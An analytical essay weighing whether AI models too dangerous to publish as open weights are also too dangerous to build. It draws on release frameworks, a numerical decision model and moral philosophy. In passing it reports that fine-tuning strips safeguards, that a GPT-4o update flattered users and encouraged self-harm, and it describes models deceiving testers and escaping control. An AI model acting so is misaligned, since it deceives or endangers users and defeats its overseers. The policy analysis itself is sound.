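# Is an AI model that is too dangerous to publish also too dangerous to build?

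## What choices lie between not building a model and publishing it?

A large AI model gets its abilities from training rather than from instructions that programmers write by hand. A developer feeds enormous amounts of text, images or other data to a network of connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce errors in the output. Those strengths, called the model's weights, are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

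Much of the dispute about release arises because a model's weights are expensive to make but cost almost nothing to copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) noted that a set of weights usually came to less than 256 gigabytes, which people can share easily and without trace.

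Developers put safeguards in the model's weights and on their own servers. They build the first kind into the weights by training the model further to decline dangerous requests. On their servers, they filter certain questions and answers, run software that looks for patterns of misuse, and set rules for closing the accounts of people who abuse the service. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the server safeguards and train it to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious.

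A model with public weights is usually best described as "open-weight", though people often call it "open source". In software, "open source" has since 1998 meant code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on under a licence that meets ten criteria. Most developers who release a model keep back the training code and data, and some attach conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. These limits matter little to a discussion of danger, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model, and a licence will not stop a person planning serious harm.

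### The ladder of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. Both scales cover only existing models, so considering whether to build a model at all requires adding a level at the bottom for not building it.

| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor or withdraw | What nobody can undo |
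|---|---|---|---|
| Not training | Nobody | There is nothing to monitor | Nothing, except the time and benefits lost by waiting |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | All use, in principle; the developer can shut the model down or delete it | Whatever staff and systems have already done with it, and any theft of the weights |
| Restricted access | Chosen people or organisations | Use on the developer's servers; the developer can end a partner's access | Answers already given, and any copy of the weights that has left the building |
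| Public service | Anyone who signs up and keeps to the terms | Requests and answers; the developer can change filters, ban accounts or retire the model | Answers already given and harm already done with them |
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, owned or rented | Almost nothing; hosting sites can remove their copies if they choose | The publication itself, and every altered copy that follows |

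A developer can build a model without giving it a particular dangerous capability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend leaving hazardous material out of the training data, because nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering sharply cut models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some experiments but did little when OpenAI tried it on its gpt-oss model. They also doubt how well it can work for hacking, where attack and defence require many of the same skills. A user can also give a filtered model the missing information.

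Internal use is already a form of deployment, though the least visible one. Solaiman points out that when a model is fully closed, people outside a small group may not even know it exists. The developer then has full control, and nobody else can check how it uses the model.

Restricted access covers two different arrangements. If the chosen partners send their requests to the developer's servers, the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company kept from the public in 2026 because of its hacking ability, is the best-known recent model with restricted access. If the partners receive the weights, containment depends on every partner keeping the file safe. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and they were on the open internet a week later.

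A developer that offers a model as a public service can still withdraw a version of it, even if millions of people use it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. The developer's control is imperfect, since users do find phrasings that get past the safeguards. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published the model's weights that year, and people were downloading them more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could only have issued a corrected version and hoped that people would switch to it.

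*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) marks a break in the scale at the point where weights become public. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access or shut the system down. A developer who has withheld a model can still publish it later, as Tse and colleagues observe, but cannot withdraw it once it is published. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote their framework, released its GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely through its own service, and finally as public weights.

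This makes withholding attractive to anyone who is unsure, because if withholding is a mistake, the world loses only the benefits it would have had in the meantime. It is harder to say whether building is reversible. Deleting a model fully reverses the decision to build it only if the developer still holds every copy.

### Danger compared with what?

Harm done with a published model might have happened anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, that analysts look at marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do without it. Analysts would start with a specific threat and establish how large it already is and what defences exist. They would then assess what the open model adds and how easily society could adapt, stating their assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure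 to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those studies might have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

How much danger a published model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Almost any capable model adds some danger compared with having no such model, but publishing a model that would otherwise be offered as a service adds only the danger that the service's safeguards would have prevented, which may be a lot or very little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared open and closed models for a general audience in early 2024, in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* They found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did. Image generators were different. Microsoft quickly fixed the closed model that people had used to make fake nude pictures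 of Taylor Swift, but users can undo such a fix in a model that anyone may modify. The finding on language models describes the systems of that time, which were far weaker than today's.

The third baseline is the set of models already public. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and compared it with other models. It performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level, and in biology it was at most slightly more capable than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

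That reasoning is sound for a single release but troubling when applied to a long series. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the last one, and Bengio and colleagues give the same warning. If every release were 5 per cent more dangerous than its predecessor, each increase would look harmless, but fifteen of them would double the danger. Oddly, this baseline also means that a model too dangerous to publish one day can become acceptable the next because a competitor has published something similar.

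Even a well-chosen baseline is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, and that it cannot cover threats nobody has thought of yet.

### GPT-2

The first well-known case of a developer building a language model and then declining to publish it came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt with coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth of that size, citing worries about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive content and spam. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that holding back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk.

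OpenAI then published GPT-2 in steps, releasing a medium version in May, a larger one in August, and the full model in November. Universities and other partners studied the bigger versions before the public had them. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type more than five times as large. When OpenAI released the full model's weights, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale).

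Some people in the field thought the caution was overdone. Speaking to MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that this was a rehearsal, since a field that expects to handle high-stakes research needs precedents. The release did set a precedent, but it is weak evidence that withholding prevents harm, because GPT-2 was probably never very dangerous and nobody knows what the full model would have done if OpenAI had released it in February.

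OpenAI presented its dilemma as whether to publish. It also addressed whether to do such research at all, saying the techniques were so basic to the field that nobody could control them without slowing AI as a whole.

### What "too dangerous" would have to mean

In 2023 Seger and colleagues recommended that developers and governments recognise that some highly capable models would be "too risky to open-source, at least initially". They did not claim that any existing model had reached that point, and they expected better defences to make some withheld models safe to publish later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) went further, calling it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Seger and colleagues' alternatives to publication, such as staged release and supervised access for researchers, all require that somebody has built the model,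 so they assume that a model can be too dangerous to publish but still acceptable to build.

Whether a model can be too dangerous to publish but still acceptable to build depends on what "too dangerous to publish" means. It could mean only that withholding the model would be safer and better than publishing it. That could be true even if publishing it would leave the world better off than never building it, so nothing follows about whether to build it. In the stricter and more interesting sense, a model is too dangerous to publish when publishing it would be worse than never building it. The question is then whether building and withholding it would also be worse than never building it.

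The strong claim is that any model too dangerous to publish is also too dangerous to build. If so, there are no models that should be built but not published. The claim would be false if publishing even one model would do more harm than good, but using it under controls would do more good than harm.

The weak claim is that the danger of publishing a model is a reason to doubt that anyone should build it. A developer who accepts this may still build the model, but should explain what withholding it will prevent, for how long, and how reliably. The weak claim is hard to reject outright, because the ability that would make a model harmful if everyone had it still exists when only one company has it. People who accept the claim can disagree enormously about how strong a reason it gives.

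Timing complicates both claims, because a developer has only a forecast when it decides whether to train a model, but can test the finished model before deciding whether to publish it. Seger and colleagues note that capabilities have often arisen unexpectedly, or come to light only after deployment. A developer may therefore learn that a model is too dangerous to publish only after building it. For the developer, the useful question is whether to start training the next model if it already expects to have to withhold it.

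## When would too dangerous to publish mean too dangerous to build?

A developer that expects to have to withhold its next model could simply not train it. The argument for stopping there goes like this:

1. The model would have a capability that, in many people's hands, would do more harm than the model does good.
2. If the developer builds the model, many people will end up with it or with something equivalent, because thieves take the weights, rivals imitate the model, or the developer gives in to pressure to release it.
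3. Even if nobody else gets the model, it is as dangerous in its builder's hands as in everyone's.
4. Nobody should build a model that will do more harm than good.
5. So the developer should not build this one.

The argument needs only one of premises 2 and 3. The version with premise 2 is the escape argument. It could apply even if the developer is honest, careful and fully in control of the model, because the harm comes later and from other people. The version with premise 3 is the builder's-hands argument, in which the harm comes from the developer or the model itself, so it could apply even if nobody ever steals or copies the model. Premise 1 only sets the scale of the harm in this second version, and someone who thinks the model is dangerous to its own builder could leave that premise out and never mention publication.

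Premise 3 is more plausible for some kinds of danger than for others. Publishing a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is dangerous because, of the millions of people who could download it, a few might want to kill on a large scale. A company that has a few thousand employees and records what they ask the model is much less likely to employ such a person without noticing. But a model that deceives its testers and pursues aims of its own may do so on the developer's computers before anyone has decided whether to release it. Premise 3 is far more plausible for this danger, known as loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

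Both premises are too strong if taken literally. Usually the most anyone can defend is that many people *might* get the model, and a model in its builder's hands may be half as dangerous as a public one, or a hundredth as dangerous. If the premises are weakened enough to be believable, the conclusion no longer follows automatically. It depends on how likely the model is to escape, how bad the harm would be, and how much good the model would do while withheld.

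### Who draws the conclusion

The closest public version of the full argument is probably a dispute among AI companies' own staff. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Madison Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some would therefore keep the best models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business or science. Others say the companies should stop training new models entirely.

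Those who would stop training doubt that anyone will find a way to control the most advanced models, so they think such a model would be dangerous even if its builder never released it. An Anthropic spokesperson partly agreed, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," but did not conclude that the company should stop building. Anthropic said that its responsibility begins in training and that it may slow down or hold back, as it did when it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model. Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not report how many people want to stop.

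An essayist writing as danielms (2026) calls for a halt to frontier development in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, but treats publishing as an entirely separate question. The essayist fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. The essay argues that current open-weight models are not capable enough to start that process, and that the laboratories that might try it with them lack the computing power. On this view, a frontier model can be too dangerous to build even if its developer would never publish it, while the weaker models people can download today need no ban. The essay discloses that danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models.

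In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says his primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. He calls it "irrelevant" whether those governments publish the weights. The danger he describes comes from what those particular builders would do with their models, so it is no reason for anyone else to stop building.

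People who accept that a withheld model could escape often still reject the conclusion that it is too dangerous to build. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, pointed out in a July 2026 blog post that a withheld model is only a few terabytes of data. One person with access and bad intentions could leak it, and then "you are back in the situation of open models". A leak could be worse than a release, since developers normally publish weights only after testing, and after similar models have been available as a service for some time. antirez also expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory. Yet antirez proposes a government-recognised international safety organisation, so that no company judges its own models alone. One reason for not simply halting development is that people will die of illnesses that AI-assisted medicine might have cured.

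Like some people who would never build powerful models, Jeremy Howard, the co-founder of the research group fast.ai, believed that such models would not stay private, but he concluded that open development should be supported. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that if governments restrict open models, determined people will train their own or get hold of existing ones by "blackmail, bribery, or theft", and that only the rich and the unscrupulous would then have the most powerful technology.

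Others think it is fine to build a model and withhold it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, defended this choice in a 2016 email that Simon Willison (2024) quotes. Sutskever worried that openness would help someone unscrupulous, with a great deal of hardware, to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the technology came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" so long as everyone benefited from the results. He was writing about research findings, but the same reasoning applies to model weights.

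*Thoughts on open source AI* (2023) makes a more developed case for withholding models. Before a model was published, someone would have to find out what new harms people could cause by retraining it and connecting it to other tools. The developer would then disclose those harms and wait until society had defences against them, however many years that took. A model that could turn rocks and air into a black hole could never be published, because there would be no defence against it. The hope is that stronger, withheld models would provide much of the defence against published ones. For instance, if the best open model were always two years behind the best closed one, the closed model could catch most attacks made with the open one.

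That plan answers the escape argument but not the builder's-hands argument, because it assumes that the best closed model is well-behaved. A footnote advises readers who expect the first catastrophe to come from closed models to worry about closed models instead. The essay also discloses that its author endorsed only about half of it.

Scott Alexander does not take good behaviour for granted. "Currently nobody knows how to align AI", he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026, so the big companies do not have AI under control either. If they did, he thinks their lead of about six months over the best open model would give them time to warn everyone and prepare.

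### Putting numbers on the choice

Most of these disagreements come down to four quantities:

- A is the net benefit of building the model if its weights never escape. Any harm the model does in its builder's hands has already come off this figure.
- B is the added benefit of publishing.
- D is the harm if bad actors get the weights.
- q is the chance that withheld weights escape.

If not building is worth zero, withholding is worth A − qD, because the developer gets the benefit of the model (A) but runs a risk q of the harm (D). Publishing is worth A + B − D, because bad actors are then certain to have the weights. The builder's-hands argument is a claim that A is low or negative, and the escape argument is a claim that q is high.

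Withholding beats publishing when A − qD is greater than A + B − D. A appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves D(1 − q) > B, or D > B/(1 − q). Withholding beats not building when A − qD is greater than zero, which means D < A/q. So withholding is the best of the three choices exactly when

B/(1 − q) < D < A/q.

That range is the intermediate zone, where building a model is acceptable but publishing it is not. Suppose A is 10 and B is 4, in a unit that measures both benefits and harms. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

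| Chance of escape (q) | Publish if D is | Withhold if D is | Do not build if D is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | below 4.04 | between 4.04 and 1,000 | above 1,000 |
| 0.1 | below 4.4 | between 4.4 and 100 | above 100 |
| 0.5 | below 8 | between 8 and 20 | above 20 |
| 0.7 | below 13.3 | between 13.3 and 14.3 | above 14.3 |
| Above 0.71 | below 14 | never | above 14 |

Publishing a model with a D of 50 would be worth −36. Building and withholding it would be worth 5 if the chance of escape is 0.1, but −15 if the chance is 0.5. The model is the same in both cases, so whether anyone should build it depends on how secure it would be.

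As escape becomes more likely, the zone shrinks from both ends. The upper limit falls because withholding protects people less. The lower limit rises because there is less reason to keep the weights from honest users if bad actors will probably get them anyway. The two limits meet when q reaches A/(A + B), which is 10/14, or about 0.71. Both then equal A + B, or 14, which is also the level of harm at which publishing is no better than not building. When q is higher than that, the strong claim is true, and any model too dangerous to publish is also too dangerous to build. The developer should publish if D is below 14 and otherwise should not build.

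The figure of 14 also separates the two meanings of "too dangerous to publish". When q is 0.1, a model with a D between 4.4 and 14 is too dangerous to publish only in the looser sense, because withholding it is better than publishing it, but publishing it is still better than never having it. A model with a D between 14 and 100 is also too dangerous to publish in the stricter sense, but it is still worth building.

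The weak claim is that the danger of publishing a model is a reason to doubt that anyone should build it. The strength of that reason is q, because each extra unit of harm that publication would cause lowers the value of building and withholding the model by q units. The danger of publishing is only a slight reason not to build if security is excellent, but if security is poor, it is nearly as strong a reason against building as against publishing.

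A developer can also rearrange the upper limit to find the highest risk of escape it could accept, which is A/D. In the example, that is 20 per cent for a D of 50, 1 per cent for a D of 1,000, and one in ten thousand for a D of 100,000. For the worst catastrophes people worry about, withholding is therefore defensible only if security is close to perfect or the benefits are also enormous.

Security costs money and slows work down, but it can be well worthwhile. If a developer gave up 2 of its 10 units of benefit to cut the chance of escape from 0.5 to 0.1, the upper limit of the zone would rise from 20 to 80. The model with a D of 50 would go from a loss of 15 to a gain of 3.

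### What empties the zone

The zone is empty, so that withholding is never the best choice, under any of these conditions:

- Building does no net good even if the weights never escape (A is zero or less).
- The weights are too likely to escape (q is at least A/(A + B)).
- Nearly all the benefit comes from publishing (B is so large compared with A that even a small q reaches the same threshold).

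If A is zero or less, no amount of security helps, because the harm comes from how the developer uses the model or from what the model does to the developer. In unusual cases, publishing could still be better than not building, for example if the model would be dangerous mainly because only one company had it. The evidence about A is mixed. Mills notes that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. She also notes that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether someone thinks A is positive may depend on whether they expect more proofs or much worse break-ins.

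As for q, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that developers' security may not stop sophisticated attackers. This is only mildly reassuring, since a government that steals a model has good reason to hide it. Imitation is harder to include in q because rivals may copy only part of an ability. One way is to treat q as the share of D to expect even if the developer withholds the model. A 30 per cent chance that rivals reproduce half the danger would then add 0.15 to q.

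The condition about where the benefit lies gets less attention than theft but can matter just as much. With A at 10 and B at 90, the zone is already empty at a q of 0.1. So someone who thinks nearly all of AI's benefit comes from people owning and changing their own models will see little point in withholding a model, even if they trust the security.

The threshold for q rests on the assumption that escaped weights reach only bad actors, which may be wrong. It fits a secret theft by a spy agency, but the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model ended up on the open internet, where honest researchers could use them too. If every escape were public in this way, it would bring the benefit B along with the harm, and withholding would be worth A + q(B − D). Withholding would then be the best choice whenever D lay between B and B + A/q, a range that never disappears as long as A is positive and escape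 is not certain. At a q of 0.9, the range would still run from 4 to about 15, but withholding would gain so little over the alternatives that the range would matter little in practice.

A more dangerous model is probably also more likely to escape. It attracts thieves with more resources, and a model capable enough to do great harm may be harder to contain. If q were always one-hundredth of D, the zone would end at a D of about 32. A developer that tested its security on a model with a D of 10 would find a q of 0.1. If it assumed that q would stay at 0.1 for more dangerous models, it would wrongly put the end of the zone at 100.

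Even when the zone is not empty, a particular model can lie above it. Someone who thinks that D includes human extinction, and puts an enormous value on avoiding it, can believe that a model should not exist even if theft is unlikely, because almost any chance of escape is too much. The same person would think that many less dangerous models should exist and stay private.

### If someone else would build it anyway

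Setting the value of not building at zero assumes that nothing bad happens if the developer abstains. But another company might build the same model and lose control of the weights. If the chance of that is r, not building is worth −rD, and building adds only q − r to the chance of disaster. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.4, the added chance is 0.1, and the upper limit of the zone goes back up from 20 to 100.

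This considerably weakens the escape argument when it is addressed to a single company. The more certain it is that a capability will spread whatever anyone does, the less a company prevents by not building it. The argument is stronger again if building the model causes the spread, for example because rivals train on the model's answers or because its success shows them what is possible.

It also recovers when one decision covers all developers. If a government could stop everyone who might build the model, r would fall towards zero and the limit would return to 20. Each company could then be right to build a model with a D of 50, given what the others are doing, even though the industry as a whole would be wrong to build it. That may be why danielms, who does not expect companies to restrain themselves, asks for outside regulation rather than for one laboratory to stop.

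### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the choice as a single decision, but a developer can withhold a model for six months or for ever. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that a model withheld today can become less risky as defences improve. It proposes widening access in stages, for example through a monitored service and to vetted security teams, and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. The company admits that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them.

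If defences improve, D falls with time. *Thoughts on open source AI* criticises people who judge a future open model by the damage it would do in today's world, because society will have stronger models and better protection by the time it is released. But the chance that a withheld model escapes grows the longer it is kept. A 10 per cent risk each year comes to 41 per cent over five years. Whether it makes sense to withhold a model for a long time therefore depends on how quickly defences improve compared with how quickly the risk of theft accumulates, so a single value for each of q and D is not enough to decide.

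The kind of harm may also change over time. Alexander recalls in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who had them become a leading laboratory. He says that in fact people who get a model's weights can use it but not improve on it, because improvement takes so much computing power. If that stopped being true, D would rise sharply for models that already exist.

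Nobody can estimate D well for a model that does not exist yet. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that risks are increasingly well understood for models behind the frontier, while those of a model at the frontier may be "novel and unfamiliar". Using an average for D can hide this uncertainty. Suppose that D is almost certainly 5, but has a 1 per cent chance of being 5,000. The average is about 55, and if q is 0.5 the developer should not build. If the chance of 5,000 is really 0.1 per cent, the average drops to about 10 and withholding becomes the best choice. The decision depends on whether the probability is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and neither testing nor expert judgement can reliably tell the two apart.

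The calculation also adds up everyone's gains and losses. Much of A goes to the developer, its investors and its customers, but D falls mostly on strangers. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, because courts could not trace the rest to it or because it would go bankrupt first, would set its upper limit ten times too high. In the example with a q of 0.1, it would think it was justified in building models with a D of up to 1,000, when the true limit is 100.

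Some objections to publishing a model would remain even if everyone agreed on the expected harms and benefits. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, though he is very uncertain. He still thinks the benefits are larger, mainly because open models reduce later risks of losing control of AI. Someone who only added up expected gains and losses would campaign for release. Greenblatt would not advocate it, because of the deaths and the uncertainty of the benefits, but he thinks that people concerned with larger risks should not campaign against it.

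Other people object to who is taking the risk. antirez thinks the real danger is that a few chief executives are making hard choices for humanity, although "They were not selected to do so". A favourable value of A − qD does not answer this objection, because the people who would be harmed never agreed to the risk. Others think it matters how a harm comes about. A developer that publishes a dangerous model gives it to the murderer along with everyone else, while a developer that withholds one and has it stolen at least tried to keep it from him. The deaths count the same in the calculation, but many people would blame the first developer more.

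## Is a developer as responsible for building as for publishing?

Blaming a developer more for publishing a dangerous model than for having one stolen depends on an assumption about responsibility for harm that someone else chooses to do. Philosophers have mostly examined that assumption through small invented cases, which are useful here because they keep the harm the same and change one other thing at a time.

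In the best-known pair, by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Many philosophers disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out their replies. Warren Quinn replies that the distinction concerns justification rather than blame. Doing harm requires a much stronger justification than allowing it, but someone who has no good reason may be equally bad in either case.

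Publishing a dangerous model falls between attacking someone and standing by. Philosophers describe cases in between as enabling harm. In the strict sense, due to Philippa Foot, enabling means removing a barrier that would have stopped a harmful process already under way, and Foot counted it as a form of allowing. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat it as a separate category, and think people must make greater sacrifices to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater sacrifices to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, which they wrote with Lindauer, examines how ordinary people judge such cases and argues from the results that people treat removing a barrier as different from both doing and allowing. In everyday speech, enabling also covers handing someone the means to do harm. Publishing is enabling in both senses, since it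 gives people the weights and removes the safeguards on the developer's servers.

Whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm or only allowing it could depend on who put the barrier up. In a case by Jeff McMahan, a firefighter places a net under someone leaping from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, which kills the jumper. The enemy has killed the jumper. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch five other people, McMahan says the firefighter has only allowed the first person to die. On his account, withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm if you provided the protection yourself and it either needs your continued effort or has not yet begun to work. A developer provides its own server safeguards and has to keep them running, so publishing the model would seem to count as merely allowing harm.

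A developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot claim that it merely stopped protecting people, because it built the model. Another of the encyclopedia's cases helps explain why. An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. If the trapdoor belongs to the person who pulls the lever, McMahan's test may classify this as allowing too. Samuel Rickless points out that no threat to the man was under way until someone pulled the lever. A would-be murderer may have formed his intentions before the model existed, but the developer created the danger that the model poses.

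### Harm through another person's choice

There is an old view that someone who makes a wrong possible is shielded from responsibility when another person freely chooses to commit it. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes the version that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found in the law. Under this version, a person is normally not criminally responsible for harm that someone else freely and knowingly brings about, if the two were not acting together. Bazargan-Forward compares the underlying idea to a resistor in an electrical circuit, with responsibility weakening as it passes through another person. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish admitted that the idea's origin was "a bit mysterious", though he thought it deeply ingrained.

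Lawyers have not settled the matter either. The third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, treats carelessness that enables another person's wrongdoing like any other carelessness. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) call this an "unfortunate embrace" of a doctrine they reject.

Probability explains part of the old view. Suppose lending someone a car makes a reckless race 10 per cent likely, and the race has a 50 per cent chance of injuring somebody. The lender has created a 5 per cent risk of injury, and the driver a 50 per cent risk. But Bazargan-Forward gives an example in which the supplier creates the bigger risk. The supplier's act is 95 per cent likely to lead one person to do something with a 95 per cent chance of causing harm, and 5 per cent likely to lead another person to do something with a 5 per cent chance.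 The supplier has therefore created a risk of about 90 per cent. If the second person is the one who acts, that person has created a risk of only 5 per cent.

So many people can receive a published model that misuse may be almost certain even if each of them is very unlikely to misuse it. Suppose a million people download a model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it to kill. The chance that at least one of them does so is above 99.99 per cent. Each murderer still chooses freely, but the developer cannot truthfully say that it did not expect a murder.

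The developer presumably does not want anyone to misuse the model, and that affects how responsible it is. *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* (2023) argues that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely does, but the argument concerns people who intentionally create the conditions for the act. Most developers who publish a model are closer to the construction worker in Bazargan-Forward's example, who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks someone's property. If the vandal gets away, the owners can fairly demand compensation from the worker.

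The bulldozer analogy fits even better when a developer builds a dangerous model, guards it badly and loses it to thieves. Building a model does not by itself enable strangers to do harm, because the model must first leave the developer's control and someone must then misuse it. But the developer may release the model itself, by publishing the weights a year later under pressure from investors. If it could foresee that decision when it trained the model, it cannot treat the decision as a stranger's.

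### Making knowledge and spreading it

Scientists face a similar choice when the same research could help people or kill them, which ethicists call the dual-use dilemma. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) argue that it arises because others may misuse a well-meaning researcher's work. Their examples include people who steal a dangerous organism from the laboratory as well as people who exploit the results, so the dilemma can arise before anything is published. They presume in favour of research, because knowledge and the freedom to pursue it are both valuable, but this presumption can be overridden. In their 2008 book of the same title, they conclude that scientists should sometimes avoid a project altogether if the potential for misuse is great.

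Douglas (2014) argues in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* that scientists should consider who might misuse knowledge before producing it as well as before spreading it, just as we expect an arms manufacturer to consider who might misuse a weapon before making it as well as before selling it. Douglas rejects the attitude of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue only afterwards about how to use it.

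Douglas concedes that the exercise is harder at the earlier stage, because researchers often cannot tell what they will discover. That gives a developer some excuse if training produces a dangerous ability that nobody expected. It gives much less to a developer that has already withheld one model for its hacking ability and is now training a larger one of the same kind. Such a developer should at least ask whether different work would bring similar benefits with less risk, as *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* recommends to scientists. For example, a narrower model might be about as useful and less dangerous.

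The developer could leave all this to a regulator only if the regulator does its share. Douglas thinks such a division of labour can be efficient, as when a defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves justice to the court. But where no public body assesses a model before training, the developer has no one to leave the assessment to.

A publisher might also say that releasing weights is a form of speech, and that we do not usually hold authors responsible for what their readers do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 21: Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* explains a relevant distinction by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. His theory protects expression that leads people to act by showing them what they take to be good reasons, but not expression that gives them the means to do what they already wanted to do. Weights mostly fall in the second group. The course notes question how clean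 the distinction is, using examples that are hard to classify, such as telling a robber that a bank's security is lax.

### The duties of whoever still holds the weights

A developer that has withheld a model can still prevent its misuse, and a case about poison suggests how demanding the duty to do so is. One morning a woman puts a lethal dose of poison in a teapot that one man drinks from every afternoon. At lunchtime she can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning. Ordinarily she should save five people rather than one. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Hanna thinks that intuitively she must warn the man, because otherwise her own act will have killed him.

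A developer that builds a dangerous model is in a milder version of the poisoner's position, since it means no harm and may have had good reasons to build. Its duty to guard the weights is still stronger than a bystander's duty to help. It should not move money from security to a worthy charity, even if the charity would save more lives. But Hanna adds that the poisoner may not deliver her warning by driving over an unconscious person who is blocking the road, even if five people are about to drink the poison. By the same reasoning, there are limits to what a developer may do to contain its model.

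A developer that publishes a model still has this duty, even though it has given up the power to carry it out. It can still warn people, help to pay for defences and study how others misuse the model, but it cannot stop them, which would help most. The developer must therefore have a sufficient reason for publishing when it publishes.

A developer that withholds a dangerous model must keep it unpublished and secure for years, and the people doing this may not work there yet. The company might run short of money, sell itself or lose the staff who cared about security. This is a moral reason against building that does not apply in the same way to publishing, because nobody should take on an open-ended duty that they expect to neglect.

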